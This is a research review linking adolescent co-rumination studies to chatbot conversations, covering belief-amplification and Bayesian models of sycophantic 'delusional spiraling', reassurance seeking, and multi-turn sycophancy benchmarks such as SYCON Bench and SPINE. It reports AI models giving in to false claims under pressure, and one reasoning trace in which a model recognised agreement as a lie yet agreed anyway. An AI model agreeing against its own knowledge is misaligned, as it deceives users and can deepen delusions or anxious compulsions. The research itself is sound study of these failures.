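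The researchers chose the prompts, so unhappier people could not have steered themselves into the conversation that dwelt on feelings. The experiment therefore gives better evidence than the recordings of friends that a listener's replies can change how the speaker feels. It is also close to using a chatbot, since people typed out their troubles and read the answers. But the researchers measured feelings after a chat, and a difference in mood on one day does not show a difference in depression.

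### Co-brooding and co-reflection

If reliving and reframing have different effects, an overall score for co-rumination may combine harmful talk with useful talk. In 2014 Margot Bastin, a psychologist at KU Leuven, and her colleagues divided co-rumination into two components. They borrowed the idea from research on people who ruminate alone, in which brooding is consistently linked to depressive symptoms and reflection appears harmless or even helpful.

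Co-brooding is the more passive component, in which friends linger on bad feelings and imagine the worst. Co-reflection is a more active attempt to understand the problem and its causes. The researchers measure each with six statements from Rose's questionnaire. The statement about trying to figure out every bad thing that might happen belongs to co-brooding, and one about discussing all the reasons the problem might have happened belongs to co-reflection. Rose counts speculation as one feature, but under this division speculating about consequences can be co-brooding, while speculating about causes can be co-reflection.

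In the 2014 study, adolescents who co-brooded more had larger increases in depressive symptoms over three months, and those who co-reflected more had decreases, after controlling for earlier symptoms and solitary rumination. In *Co-Brooding and Co-Reflection as Differential Predictors of Depressive Symptoms and Friendship Quality*, Bastin, Vanhalst and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate the result. They questioned 313 Belgian pupils aged 9 to 17, then questioned them again two months later.

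| Standardized coefficient for depressive symptoms | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Co-brooding, same time | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Co-reflection, same time | −0.38 | −0.001 |
| Co-brooding, two months later | 0.16 (p = .06) | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Co-reflection, two months later | −0.17 (p = .04) | 0.17 (not significant) |

Among girls who co-reflect equally, those who co-brood one standard deviation more have about 0.4 standard deviations more depressive symptoms (first row). The links two months later are much weaker, partly because symptoms change little in that time.

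Bastin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the results in girls. Friendships may be more central to how girls see themselves, so what happens in them affects girls more. Girls may also keep thinking about problems alone in the same way they discussed them with a friend. After listing what else could go wrong, a girl may go on listing it in bed. If she and her friend worked out why a quarrel started, she may go to bed with an explanation instead. This second suggestion would explain why co-reflection could lower symptoms rather than just leave them unchanged.

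However, the later results are fragile. Most pupils had few symptoms and a small number had many, so the researchers took logarithms of the symptom scores to make them more evenly distributed. When they repeated the analysis without doing this, neither component predicted later symptoms in girls or boys, and the difference between girls and boys was no longer significant. The analysis also left out 127 pupils who changed best friends between the two surveys, and those who remained had slightly fewer depressive symptoms than the full group.

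The two components are also strongly correlated, so a girl who co-broods a lot usually co-reflects a lot too. The opposite signs in the table describe the less common girls who do much of one and little of the other. They do not mean that co-reflection protects girls who do a lot of both.

Co-reflection was associated with more help between friends (0.31), security (0.42), closeness (0.33) and companionship (0.24), all measured at the same time. Co-brooding was not associated with better friendships, and it was a marginally significant predictor of more conflict two months later (0.19, p = .06). These results fit the 2014 observations and again suggest that friends could keep the closeness without the distress.

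### From the conversation to brooding alone

In Stone and Gibb's six-month survey, co-rumination predicted more solitary rumination, which in turn predicted more depressive symptoms. *Unraveling co-rumination*, a Belgian doctoral project that ran until 2018, found the same pattern over two years and no sign of the reverse. This counts against the possibility that people who already ruminate alone are simply doing it aloud with friends.

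Lasting beliefs that people form early in life about themselves and others may also link co-rumination to depression. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* surveyed 461 Italian young adults about such beliefs. The coefficient linking co-rumination to depression fell from 0.108 to 0.009 when the researchers controlled for a group of beliefs that includes pessimism and harsh standards. They interpret this as co-rumination activating these beliefs, but they surveyed everyone only once.

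Tudder and colleagues went further than these surveys and assigned some friends to co-ruminate, which they describe as the first direct experimental manipulation of the habit. They recruited 172 pairs of close friends, mostly female students aged about 19, at a university in the American Midwest. In each pair, one randomly chosen friend, the discloser, talked about their most serious current problem, and the other responded. The researchers told 90 pairs to stay on the topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dwell on the negative emotions. They told the other 82 pairs to talk as they naturally would.

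The conversations lasted eight minutes. Assistants who did not know which instructions a pair had received watched the recordings and scored each minute for how much and how intensely each friend did the four things in the instructions. The pairs who had been told to co-ruminate scored higher, so the instructions worked.

The friends who co-ruminated rated their feelings of stress and upset at 2.62 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.92 for those who talked naturally. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, although both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The co-ruminating friends also reported more rumination during the conversation (3.44 against 3.12).

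The difference in rumination is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the four items was "I kept going over and over the same thing," which is more or less what the researchers had told these participants to do. Also, only the listeners ruminated more when the pair co-ruminated. Among the women who disclosed a problem, rumination was high in both conditions. Researchers would need to contact the friends again that evening or the next day to find out whether the conversation increases brooding afterwards.

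### Stress during the conversation

In studies published in 2008 and 2011, Jennifer Byrd-Craven and her colleagues measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the saliva of female friends. According to a summary by Tudder and colleagues, friends who co-ruminated more while discussing problems had higher cortisol, but this link did not appear in a comparison group who talked about something else.

The comparison group makes it unlikely that some pairs have high cortisol no matter what they discuss. But as Tudder and colleagues point out, the evidence is correlational because the amount of co-rumination was observed rather than assigned. Friends with worse problems may both talk about them more intensely and have higher cortisol.

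In their own experiment, Tudder and colleagues measured how the heart and blood vessels responded instead. Under stress, the heart beats faster and harder. When people feel able to cope, their blood vessels widen and the heart pumps more blood, which psychologists call challenge. When the demands seem more than they can manage, the vessels stay relatively narrow and the heart pumps little more than before, which is called threat. The most telling measure is total peripheral resistance, roughly average blood pressure divided by the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. A larger rise suggests more threat.

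The researchers compared the last minute of rest with the first minute of conversation. Using their model, they estimated that resistance rose by about 358 units in disclosers who had been told to co-ruminate and by 244 in disclosers who talked naturally. For listeners, the increases were 129 and 206, respectively. Co-rumination had no significant effect on the two friends' average, but it was associated with a wide gap between them. Among women, the difference between the two groups of disclosers was statistically significant.

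This suggests that having to dig into a problem is more threatening for the person who has it. But the friends had hardly begun to talk in the first minute, and they had just spent three minutes alone gathering their thoughts after reading the instructions, so their bodies may have been reacting to the prospect of an uncomfortable conversation. The result held when the researchers controlled for how demanding people found the instructions, which partly answers this objection. The women who reacted most strongly also calmed down quickly over the following minutes, so there is no evidence here that stress builds up during co-rumination.

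Unexpectedly, listeners in the experiment felt more understood and cared for by their friend when the pair co-ruminated, but disclosers felt equally understood in both conditions. The average rating across all participants was 6.34 out of 7, so disclosers who already felt very well understood may have had no room to give a higher rating.

### New trouble with other people

Depressed people sometimes cause some of the stress that keeps them depressed, for example by quarrelling with friends or driving them away. Psychologists call this stress generation. Co-rumination might add to this stress if a depressed teenager exhausts her friends by talking about her problems, or acts on a bleak theory that she and a friend worked out. In a survey by Hankin, Stone and Wright, co-rumination predicted more stress in adolescents' relationships, which is consistent with this idea.

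The findings are more complicated when studies look at girls and boys separately. Bastin and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Rose and colleagues in which, among boys, depressive symptoms were associated with more peer stress only in those who did not co-ruminate. *Unraveling co-rumination* followed adolescents for a year and found that, when they had trouble with other people, depressive symptoms were higher in girls who co-ruminated a lot and in boys who co-ruminated little.

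The 2017 study examined whether depressed adolescents have more trouble with their peers, while the doctoral project examined whether trouble makes adolescents more depressed. Both suggest that co-rumination may protect boys, perhaps because boys who never confide in anyone face their troubles alone. Neither gives much support to the idea that co-rumination makes every depressed adolescent create more stress.

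*Co-rumination and conversational self-focus* (2023) contrasts co-rumination, which draws friends together, with the habit of turning every conversation back to oneself. Friends increasingly reject adolescents who have this habit. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* notes that adolescents with symptoms may turn conversations back to themselves or ask for constant reassurance, which can leave the friend irritated or helpless. Friends can also take on each other's distress as if it were their own. Psychologists call this empathetic distress, and it is one way symptoms may spread within a friendship.

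The new trouble could equally be with the person being discussed. If Hanna and her friend persuade each other that Ruth never cared, Hanna may answer Ruth's next message coldly and start a real quarrel, even if the friend stays patient throughout. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to record whom each new conflict was with.

### A trial of changing the habit

Patricia Vuijk of Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences and her colleagues designed the Dutch mindfulness trial for 160 pairs of female friends aged 13 to 15. In each pair, at least one girl had to score a standard deviation or more above average on a short co-rumination questionnaire. Half of the pairs would receive the program, called Happy Friends, Positive Minds, and the other half would receive their usual teaching and care.

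The program has 14 weekly online lessons and an app that the friends use together. Mindfulness here means paying attention to one's thoughts, feelings and bodily sensations without judging them. The girls can still confide in each other, but they learn to notice how they talk, to balance problems with good news and shared activities, and to keep a friend's distress separate from their own.

The researchers planned to measure the girls six times, with the last round a year after the program. The main outcomes are the co-rumination questionnaire, depressive symptoms and an observed conversation about problems, adapted from the 2014 study. The observed conversation matters because girls who have just spent 14 weeks learning that co-rumination is risky might report less of it without talking any differently. The control group accounts for the tendency of unusually high scores to fall on their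 own.

No results from the trial appear to have been published as of December 2026, so it can't yet show whether the habit can be changed. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The Happy Friends, Positive Minds cluster randomized controlled trial* (2023), lists it as ongoing, with completion planned for July 2026. Vuijk is also leading a second trial, whose protocol is Hogeschool Rotterdam's *The Girls United study* (2025). Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch research register, lists it for the school years 2025/26 and 2026/27. The second trial also uses 14 lessons and the app but randomizes whole classrooms, which should make it harder for girls in the program to pass on what they learn to girls in the control group.

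The observed conversations will help to interpret the results when they appear. If the girls talk differently and have fewer symptoms, that would support the idea that co-rumination does harm, particularly if symptoms fall most in the pairs whose conversations changed most. If the conversations don't change, the trial will have shown that this program could not change the habit, but not whether the habit is harmful.

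### Which mechanisms need a second person

Several of these mechanisms depend only on what the listener says. A chatbot can draw out more problem talk with questions, as Hanna's did when it asked about March. It can prompt her to relive the cancelled trip or to reframe it, as the chat partners did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. It can also co-brood by suggesting further bad consequences, whether or not it has feelings about them. Hanna only has to remember the conversation to brood afterwards, so a chatbot could contribute to that too.

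It is less clear whether the stress reaction would occur with a language model. Tudder and colleagues observed it most clearly in people disclosing their own problem, and instructions to dig into bad feelings could produce it in a typed conversation. But the researchers argue that part of the threat comes from the risk of being rejected by a friend, and Hanna may not fear rejection by a program.

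Other mechanisms, such as contagion and rejection, need a second person with feelings or problems of their own. A chatbot will not drop Hanna for talking only about herself, so that form of stress generation cannot occur between them. Hanna can still get into trouble with Ruth, because that only requires her to act on what the chatbot has endorsed.

Closeness may also depend partly on having two people. In *It takes two to co-ruminate*, the benefits appeared when both friends were stuck on the problem, and a chatbot can at most write as if it were stuck. In Tudder and colleagues' experiment, co-rumination increased closeness only for listeners, but a chatbot's user is nearly always the one disclosing. These laboratory studies give more reason to expect that a chatbot will reproduce the dwelling on problems than that the dwelling itself will make users feel closer to it.

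## Theories of the feedback loop between a user and a chatbot

Research on co-rumination explains how two friends keep each other talking about a problem. Most theories about chatbots instead explain how a conversation strengthens a belief, often a false one, and some are precise enough to simulate on a computer. An older theory from clinical psychology, about people who repeatedly ask for reassurance, may describe some chatbot users better than either.

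### Belief amplification in both directions

*Technological folie à deux* calls its theory bidirectional belief amplification. Applied to Hanna, the loop has five steps.

1. Hanna suspects that work was just an excuse, and words her message accordingly. People favor information that fits what they already believe, so she asks for an opinion on her suspicion, and not for other explanations.
2. The model adapts to her message. For every reply it receives the whole conversation so far as input, sometimes with stored notes about the user, and produces text that fits. Preference training has also made agreement more likely.
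3. The chatbot replies, fluently and confidently, that her suspicion is reasonable.
4. Hanna takes the reply as an outside opinion, although it is largely her own view returned to her. Her belief grows stronger.
5. She states the belief more firmly in her next message. That message joins the conversation history, so the model now adapts to a more one-sided account.

The loop doesn't require the chatbot to believe anything. A user can also become more convinced that the chatbot understands her, which makes her trust it more and may lead her to spend less time with people who would contradict her. The researchers expect the loop to be strongest in people who are isolated or who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative and that nobody knows how common the loop is.

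To try out the idea, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other for ten turns. One copy played an employee, with a set level of paranoia, whose team had gone to lunch without them. The other played the chatbot in one of six styles, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. The researchers ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of paranoia level and chatbot style, and had another copy of the model rate the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

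Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the employee's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the employee's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450). Both results held after controls for each speaker's own earlier paranoia, the pairing and the stage of the conversation.

However, the simulation can't show that a chatbot would drift into reinforcing paranoia during a long conversation, which is part of what the theory has to explain. The researchers thought this might happen, so they told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. A language model also played the employee, and it may pick up another speaker's tone more readily than a person does. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a model adapts to a paranoid user than that a person adapts to a paranoid-sounding model. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) has since found signs of influence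 in both directions in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions.

### A Bayesian model of delusional spiraling

Belief amplification relies partly on biases in human reasoning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a user without those biases would be safe. It simulates an ideal Bayesian user, who revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. It defines a delusional spiral as a rise in her confidence in something false as the conversation goes on.

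The model has four main variables:

- *H* is the fact in question. In the researchers' example, *H* = 1 means that vaccines are safe and *H* = 0 means that they are dangerous. The truth is always *H* = 1.
- *p*(*H*) is the user's current confidence in each possibility.
- *D* is a piece of evidence, such as a news headline, which can be reassuring or alarming. The bot sees two new ones in each round.
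- π is the probability that the bot responds sycophantically in a given round.

Each round begins with the user voicing an opinion. She chooses it at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The bot then reports one headline, and she updates her belief:

new *p*(*H*) ∝ *p*(reply | *H*) × old *p*(*H*)

She multiplies her old confidence in each possibility by how likely the reply would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

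To give an impartial response, the bot picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully. To give a sycophantic one, it chooses whichever report would most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. The bot isn't trying to persuade her of any particular view. Chandra and colleagues take a π of 50% to 70% from a 2025 benchmark as a rough estimate for leading models.

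They set the probability of an alarming headline at 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Suppose the user starts out undecided, at 50%, and happens to mention doubts about the flu shot. A sycophantic bot answers with an alarming headline. Her new confidence that vaccines are dangerous is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

She is now 60% sure, so she has a 60% chance of voicing the same doubt in the next round. If she does, and the bot gives her another alarming headline, her confidence rises to 69%, and after a third such round to 77%. Each alarming headline multiplies her odds by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure, the level at which the researchers call the spiral catastrophic.

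The user's arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. She therefore treats every headline as evidence about vaccines, when the sycophantic bot chose each one to match what she had just said.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π they tried. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot (π = 0). They became more common as π rose, reaching 50% of conversations when the bot was always sycophantic (π = 1). In the other half, the user became just as sure of the truth, because the bot supported whichever opinion the user began to favor. Sycophancy did harm in the model beyond the harm of false statements, since a bot that made up headlines at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer catastrophic spirals at every π above zero.

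The model suits beliefs about vaccines better than beliefs about Ruth. Hanna's chatbot knows only what Hanna has told it about Ruth, so an ideal reasoner would learn very little from its opinion. Hanna becomes more confident only if she treats the chatbot's interpretation of her own story as new evidence, a mistake that people probably make but an ideal reasoner wouldn't.

### True statements and informed users

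Chandra and colleagues next restricted the bot to true headlines, though it could still choose between the two it had. Because vaccines are safe in the model, any one headline has only a 40% chance of being alarming, but the chance that at least one of the two is alarming is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A sycophantic bot can therefore answer the user's doubts with a true but alarming headline 64% of the time.

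When the user instead says that vaccines are safe, the bot reports an alarming headline only if both available headlines are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. With these numbers, a user who is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices the belief so often that an always sycophantic bot is more likely than not to push her further from the truth. Three more alarming headlines than reassuring ones are enough to take an undecided user past that threshold. In the simulations, restricting the bot to true statements reduced catastrophic spirals, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot, even when π was only 0.1.

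The researchers also tried warning the user. This informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but not how often the bot is sycophantic, so she has to estimate π and *H* together. She can do this because sycophancy changes the pattern of replies. If she is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she should expect an impartial bot to produce an alarming headline 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If the bot produces one every time she voices the belief, she soon has reason to suspect it of sycophancy.

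Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among informed users. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but became less frequent from 0.6 up, where the sycophancy is easy to notice. Informing users and also restricting the bot to the truth did not eliminate the problem either. For informed users, the truthful bot was more dangerous than the one that could make things up, probably because a selection of true headlines looks more like honest reporting.

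The remaining risk is provably small. If a reasoner starts undecided and understands her source correctly, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The large effects in the model therefore come from users who wrongly trust the bot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very slight increase in risk matters when so many people use chatbots. Real users may also do worse than ideal ones after a warning. The researchers mention two men who continued to spiral after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

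### Growing confidence without learning

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. In their model, a user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot responds with examples that fit it instead of examples drawn from the world at large. They prove that, averaged over many such users, beliefs move no closer to the truth, but each user becomes surer of the hypothesis they stated.

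They tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. After each guess, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to contradict it.

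| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1% |
| Confirming the guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised participants' confidence about as much as a chatbot explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. The success of the random sequences supports the theory, since only they didn't depend on the guess. The results for the contradicting chatbot fit less well, because it did not do significantly better than the confirming one. A number puzzle that takes about five minutes is also very different from a quarrel with a friend, where there may be no right answer and the user cares far more about the outcome.

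### Stronger conviction or lower mood

Chandra and colleagues suggest that co-rumination, in which two teenagers repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts, is another spiral of the kind they modeled. But their model predicts stronger conviction, while co-rumination predicts lower mood, and either can occur without the other. A user who becomes certain that he has made a great mathematical discovery may be elated. Hanna could be right about Ruth and still make herself miserable by going over it every evening.

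The two predictions coincide if the belief is depressing. Suppose *H* = 0 means "my friends don't like me". A user who becomes surer of this will probably feel worse, and a depressed user is likely to voice it more often, so the bot will usually support it. But the model also predicts that a user who happens to voice hope early on will grow steadily more confident of being liked. Rose's account of co-rumination includes no such upward spiral, because dwelling on bad feelings is part of her definition.

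A study that measured only certainty or only low mood could easily miss a change in the other. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, neither built up. This is some evidence against both predictions for ordinary users, but wiping the chat history between sessions removed part of the feedback loop.

### Reassurance seeking as a rival explanation

Suppose Hanna is more worried than angry. She asks the chatbot whether Ruth hates her now, and it says this is very unlikely. She relaxes. By evening she realizes she never mentioned how harsh her message was. She thinks the answer may not count, so she asks again.

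Psychologists call this excessive reassurance seeking. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* attributes it to negative reinforcement, in which a behavior becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Reassurance reduces Hanna's anxiety, so she is more likely to ask for it the next time she feels anxious. Many people then doubt whether the reassurance was sincere or well informed, and ask for more.

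In *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, Wang (2026) gives two more reasons why the habit persists. Hanna may credit the chatbot's answer for her relief, and so never find out that the worry would have passed on its own. Reassurance also tends to lose its effect with repetition, so she needs more of it to feel as calm as before.

*Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) pooled 38 studies with 6,973 participants and found a correlation of 0.32 between excessive reassurance seeking and depression. That is more than twice the pooled figure of 0.128 for co-rumination, although the two analyses covered different people and questionnaires. The correlation was stronger when people described their own habits than when researchers interviewed them, so part of it may reflect how depressed people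 see themselves. *Excessive Reassurance Seeking* identifies reassurance seeking as a risk factor for later depressive symptoms. It reports six studies, including one that followed people who had no symptoms at the start.

Some people already use chatbots compulsively, for example to seek reassurance. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analyzed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people repeat certain behaviors to relieve distressing thoughts. In 31 of the posts, the writers described using AI as part of a compulsion, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions for them. Several wanted to stop and couldn't, and one wondered whether the chatbot was making their anxiety worse. Because Barkhuff searched for posts about AI, the sample can't show how common this use is, even among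 people with OCD.

Reassurance differs from agreement. If Hanna says that Ruth must hate her, the reassuring reply is to disagree. A test for agreement with the user's view would count this reply as good, though it may still feed the habit of seeking reassurance. Wang gave four models posts from people seeking reassurance and found that all four gave some replies likely to reinforce this habit. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often gave immediate, confident reassurance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often set limits but frequently invited the user to keep reasoning with them, which sounds closer to co-rumination.

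### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead us to expect different patterns in a user's conversations, moods and beliefs.

| What researchers could observe | Co-rumination | Reassurance seeking | Belief amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user returns to | The same problem, with new details and causes | The same worried question | A theory that becomes bolder |
| Mood after a reply | No better, or worse | Better for a short time | Depends on the belief |
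| Certainty | No clear prediction | Rises, then fades | Rises and stays high |
| Timing | Long conversations | Repeated requests as relief wears off | Each conversation builds on the last |

Timing would be particularly useful for distinguishing co-rumination from reassurance seeking. Co-rumination should make conversations longer, while a reassurance seeker may leave satisfied after one reply and return within the hour. A researcher who measured only conversation length would miss the reassurance seeking, because ten short visits can look like light use.

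Researchers could also vary the chatbot's reply. A firm, comforting answer should leave a co-ruminating user with less to speculate about, but make an anxious user more likely to ask again. Reframing could also have mixed effects. Suggesting that Ruth may have had a bad week could help Hanna if she is looking for reasons to blame Ruth, but if she is afraid that Ruth hates her, it could reassure her only briefly and lead her to ask again.

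More than one explanation can apply to the same person. *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* cites evidence that people who co-ruminate more also tend to seek more reassurance. Hanna might go to the chatbot for comfort, stay to analyze Ruth's motives, and leave more convinced of her theory about Ruth.

### How a chatbot differs from a friend

A chatbot has no problems of its own, so Hanna can't learn that it has suffered too, or feel useful by helping it. This probably weakens the part of co-rumination that brings friends closer. A friend's troubles would also take up some of the conversation, but with a chatbot Hanna can spend all of it on her own. The conversation then resembles verbal rumination, in which one person does all the disclosing. The daily-relations study cites research in which people were anxious and brooded after verbal rumination whether the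 support they got was good or poor, so a kind and skillful chatbot might not prevent the harm.

Some users come to feel that a chatbot has needs. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots and found that some users felt guilt or obligation towards the chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. These users may be partly imagining the friend's side of the relationship, which is missing with a chatbot.

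A chatbot also can't catch Hanna's distress through emotional contagion, so it lacks a friend's reason to change the subject. It can still match her tone without feeling anything, as the simulated chatbot did when the employee's messages became more paranoid, and she may feel worse after reading a gloomier version of her own thoughts.

Having no listener who loses patience matters most when a user keeps asking for the same thing. Wang points out that a friend will eventually say they have already answered the question, whereas a chatbot will keep answering. Some participants in Barkhuff's study had turned to chatbots to avoid bothering friends or family. One suspected that their friends took the end of the questions as a sign of improvement. In such cases, the user no longer encounters a friend's impatience, and people who might have helped don't see the problem.

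A friend's impatience can do harm too. Across 16 studies, people who sought more reassurance also experienced somewhat more rejection (a correlation of 0.14), and rejection can make people depressed. Hanna avoids this rejection with a chatbot, but the chatbot doesn't have to keep reassuring her indefinitely. One writer in Barkhuff's study reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions. Developers can influence which of these happens more often, but they can't fully control it.

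Whether erasing the chatbot's memory weakens the loop depends on whether the chatbot or the user sustains it. Mehta and colleagues estimated that the strongest accumulated influence in their chat logs was the effect of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones. Clearing the history would interrupt this, unless a memory feature carried the same ideas into the next session. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, however, the chatbot has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion, but spirals still occur because the user remembers earlier exchanges.

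Forgetting earlier sessions can even deprive a chatbot of information that would have helped it slow the feedback loop. Hanna may open a new session by saying that a friend doesn't care about her. The chatbot has no record that this started as a guess about one cancelled trip, or that she has already asked about it four times. Another friend who had been there from the start could remind her that Ruth may have cancelled because she had to work.

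## Controlled tests of whether models agree more as a conversation goes on

To test whether a model agrees more late in a conversation than early on, researchers hold hundreds of conversations with it and score its replies. In most of these tests, a user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, writes the messages. An LLM judge, another language model with a written rubric, scores the replies. Models give in more often in longer conversations, but the cause is hard to identify. The conversation may change how the model behaves, the simulated user may push harder over time, or the model may just have more chances to give in.

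### How long a model holds out

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced a test called SYCON Bench. It has 500 conversations of five exchanges, each consisting of a user message and a reply. In 100 of them the model must defend one side of a debate while the user disagrees. In 200 the user's question takes a stereotype for granted, and in the other 200 it takes a false fact for granted. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether each reply keeps to the right position, and the researchers calculate two scores:

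- Turn of Flip measures how long the model holds out before its first lapse.
- Number of Flips counts how often the model changes sides from one reply to the next.

Suppose a model has to argue that Hanna should hear Ruth's side before ending the friendship. It does so in its first two replies, tells Hanna to drop Ruth in the third, returns to its original position in the fourth and abandons it again in the fifth. If each reply scores 1 for keeping the position and 0 for abandoning it, the scores are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The Turn of Flip is 2, the number of replies before the model first abandoned its position. (Some published averages are below 1, so the researchers must be counting only the replies before the first change.) The Number of Flips is 3 because the model changed position three times. A model that abandoned its position in the third reply and never returned to it (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) would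 have the same Turn of Flip but only one flip.

Hong and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from early 2025. In debates, OpenAI's o3-mini kept its position for an average of 4.97 out of five replies and almost never changed it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, kept its position for 0.83 replies and changed it 2.63 times. The type of conversation also mattered. GPT-4o kept its position for 4.67 replies in debates but only 1.23 when the question contained a stereotype.

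Neither score measures whether a model becomes more likely to lapse as the conversation goes on. The imaginary model from the first section would have an average Turn of Flip of 3.7 and an average Number of Flips of 0.7, even though its chance of lapsing is 10% in every reply.

In the debates, the user answers every reply with the same request, which begins "I do not agree with your argument", so the pressure never increases. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had taken the assigned side in its first reply, it still held that side after the first objection only 14.5% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter version always did. Because the smaller model usually gave in after one objection, a longer conversation had little room to make it more agreeable.

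### Twenty-five replies to a stubborn user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs each conversation until the model gives in or has written 25 replies. It uses 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype, from the same sources as SYCON Bench. The simulated user never concedes, must bring a new argument every time and chooses from a menu of 24 tactics. The judge scores each reply from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse). A collapse means the model states the false claim in its own voice as a general truth, so a reply that only wavers doesn't count.

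In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and still held that position in its ninth reply, but in its twelfth it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it had identified agreement as a lie and planned a correction, which it then left out of the reply. The researchers could read the reasoning of four models. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analyzed where these models gave in, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so the models had not simply lost track of the truth.

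The table shows the percentage of false-fact conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by a given reply. The first row shows the percentages expected if the risk of collapse were a constant 10% per reply.

| | By reply 5 | Reply 10 | Reply 15 | Reply 20 | Reply 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% risk | 41 | 65 | 79 | 88 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
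| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

The totals in every row can never fall, because a collapsed conversation stays in the count. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are close to those of the imaginary model that never changes. A better test for escalation is the share of surviving conversations that collapse in each stretch of five replies. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 42% (42 of 100) in the first five replies to 34% (20 of 58), 21% (8 of 38), 7% (2 of 30) and 7% (2 of 28) in the stretches that followed.

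Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception. It collapsed in 51% of conversations during the first five replies and in 86% of the remaining conversations during the next five. The first reply comes before any pushback, which lowers the first figure slightly, but far too little to explain the gap. On the stereotype questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses in the first five replies and 10 in the next five. For most models on both kinds of question, the risk of collapse in conversations that had not yet collapsed was lower after the tenth reply than before it.

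The average risk of collapse can fall even if no conversation becomes safer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of collapsing in each reply on half of the questions and a 2% chance on the other half. The average risk in the first reply is 21%. By the sixth, most conversations about the high-risk questions have ended, and the average risk in those that remain is about 5%, although the risk on each question hasn't changed. A falling average could therefore hide some escalation within conversations. Tang and colleagues also found that when a model's position weakened, this did not reliably predict a later collapse, which is some evidence against a steady slide. Models sometimes recovered after a partial concession.

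### Scoring every reply separately

The most direct way to test whether the failure rate rises is to score every reply and compare the fifth with the first. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, did this for 289 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on topics such as abortion, vaccines and a wealth tax. The simulated user kept asking for the model's opinion in some conversations, and in others argued a case without ever asking for it.

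When the user had stated an opinion and then asked for the model's, the model took the user's side in 22% of first replies and 71% of fifth replies. When the user argued instead, agreement rose from 41% to 78%. Each percentage covers one reply per conversation, so agreement did not rise just because longer conversations contain more replies.

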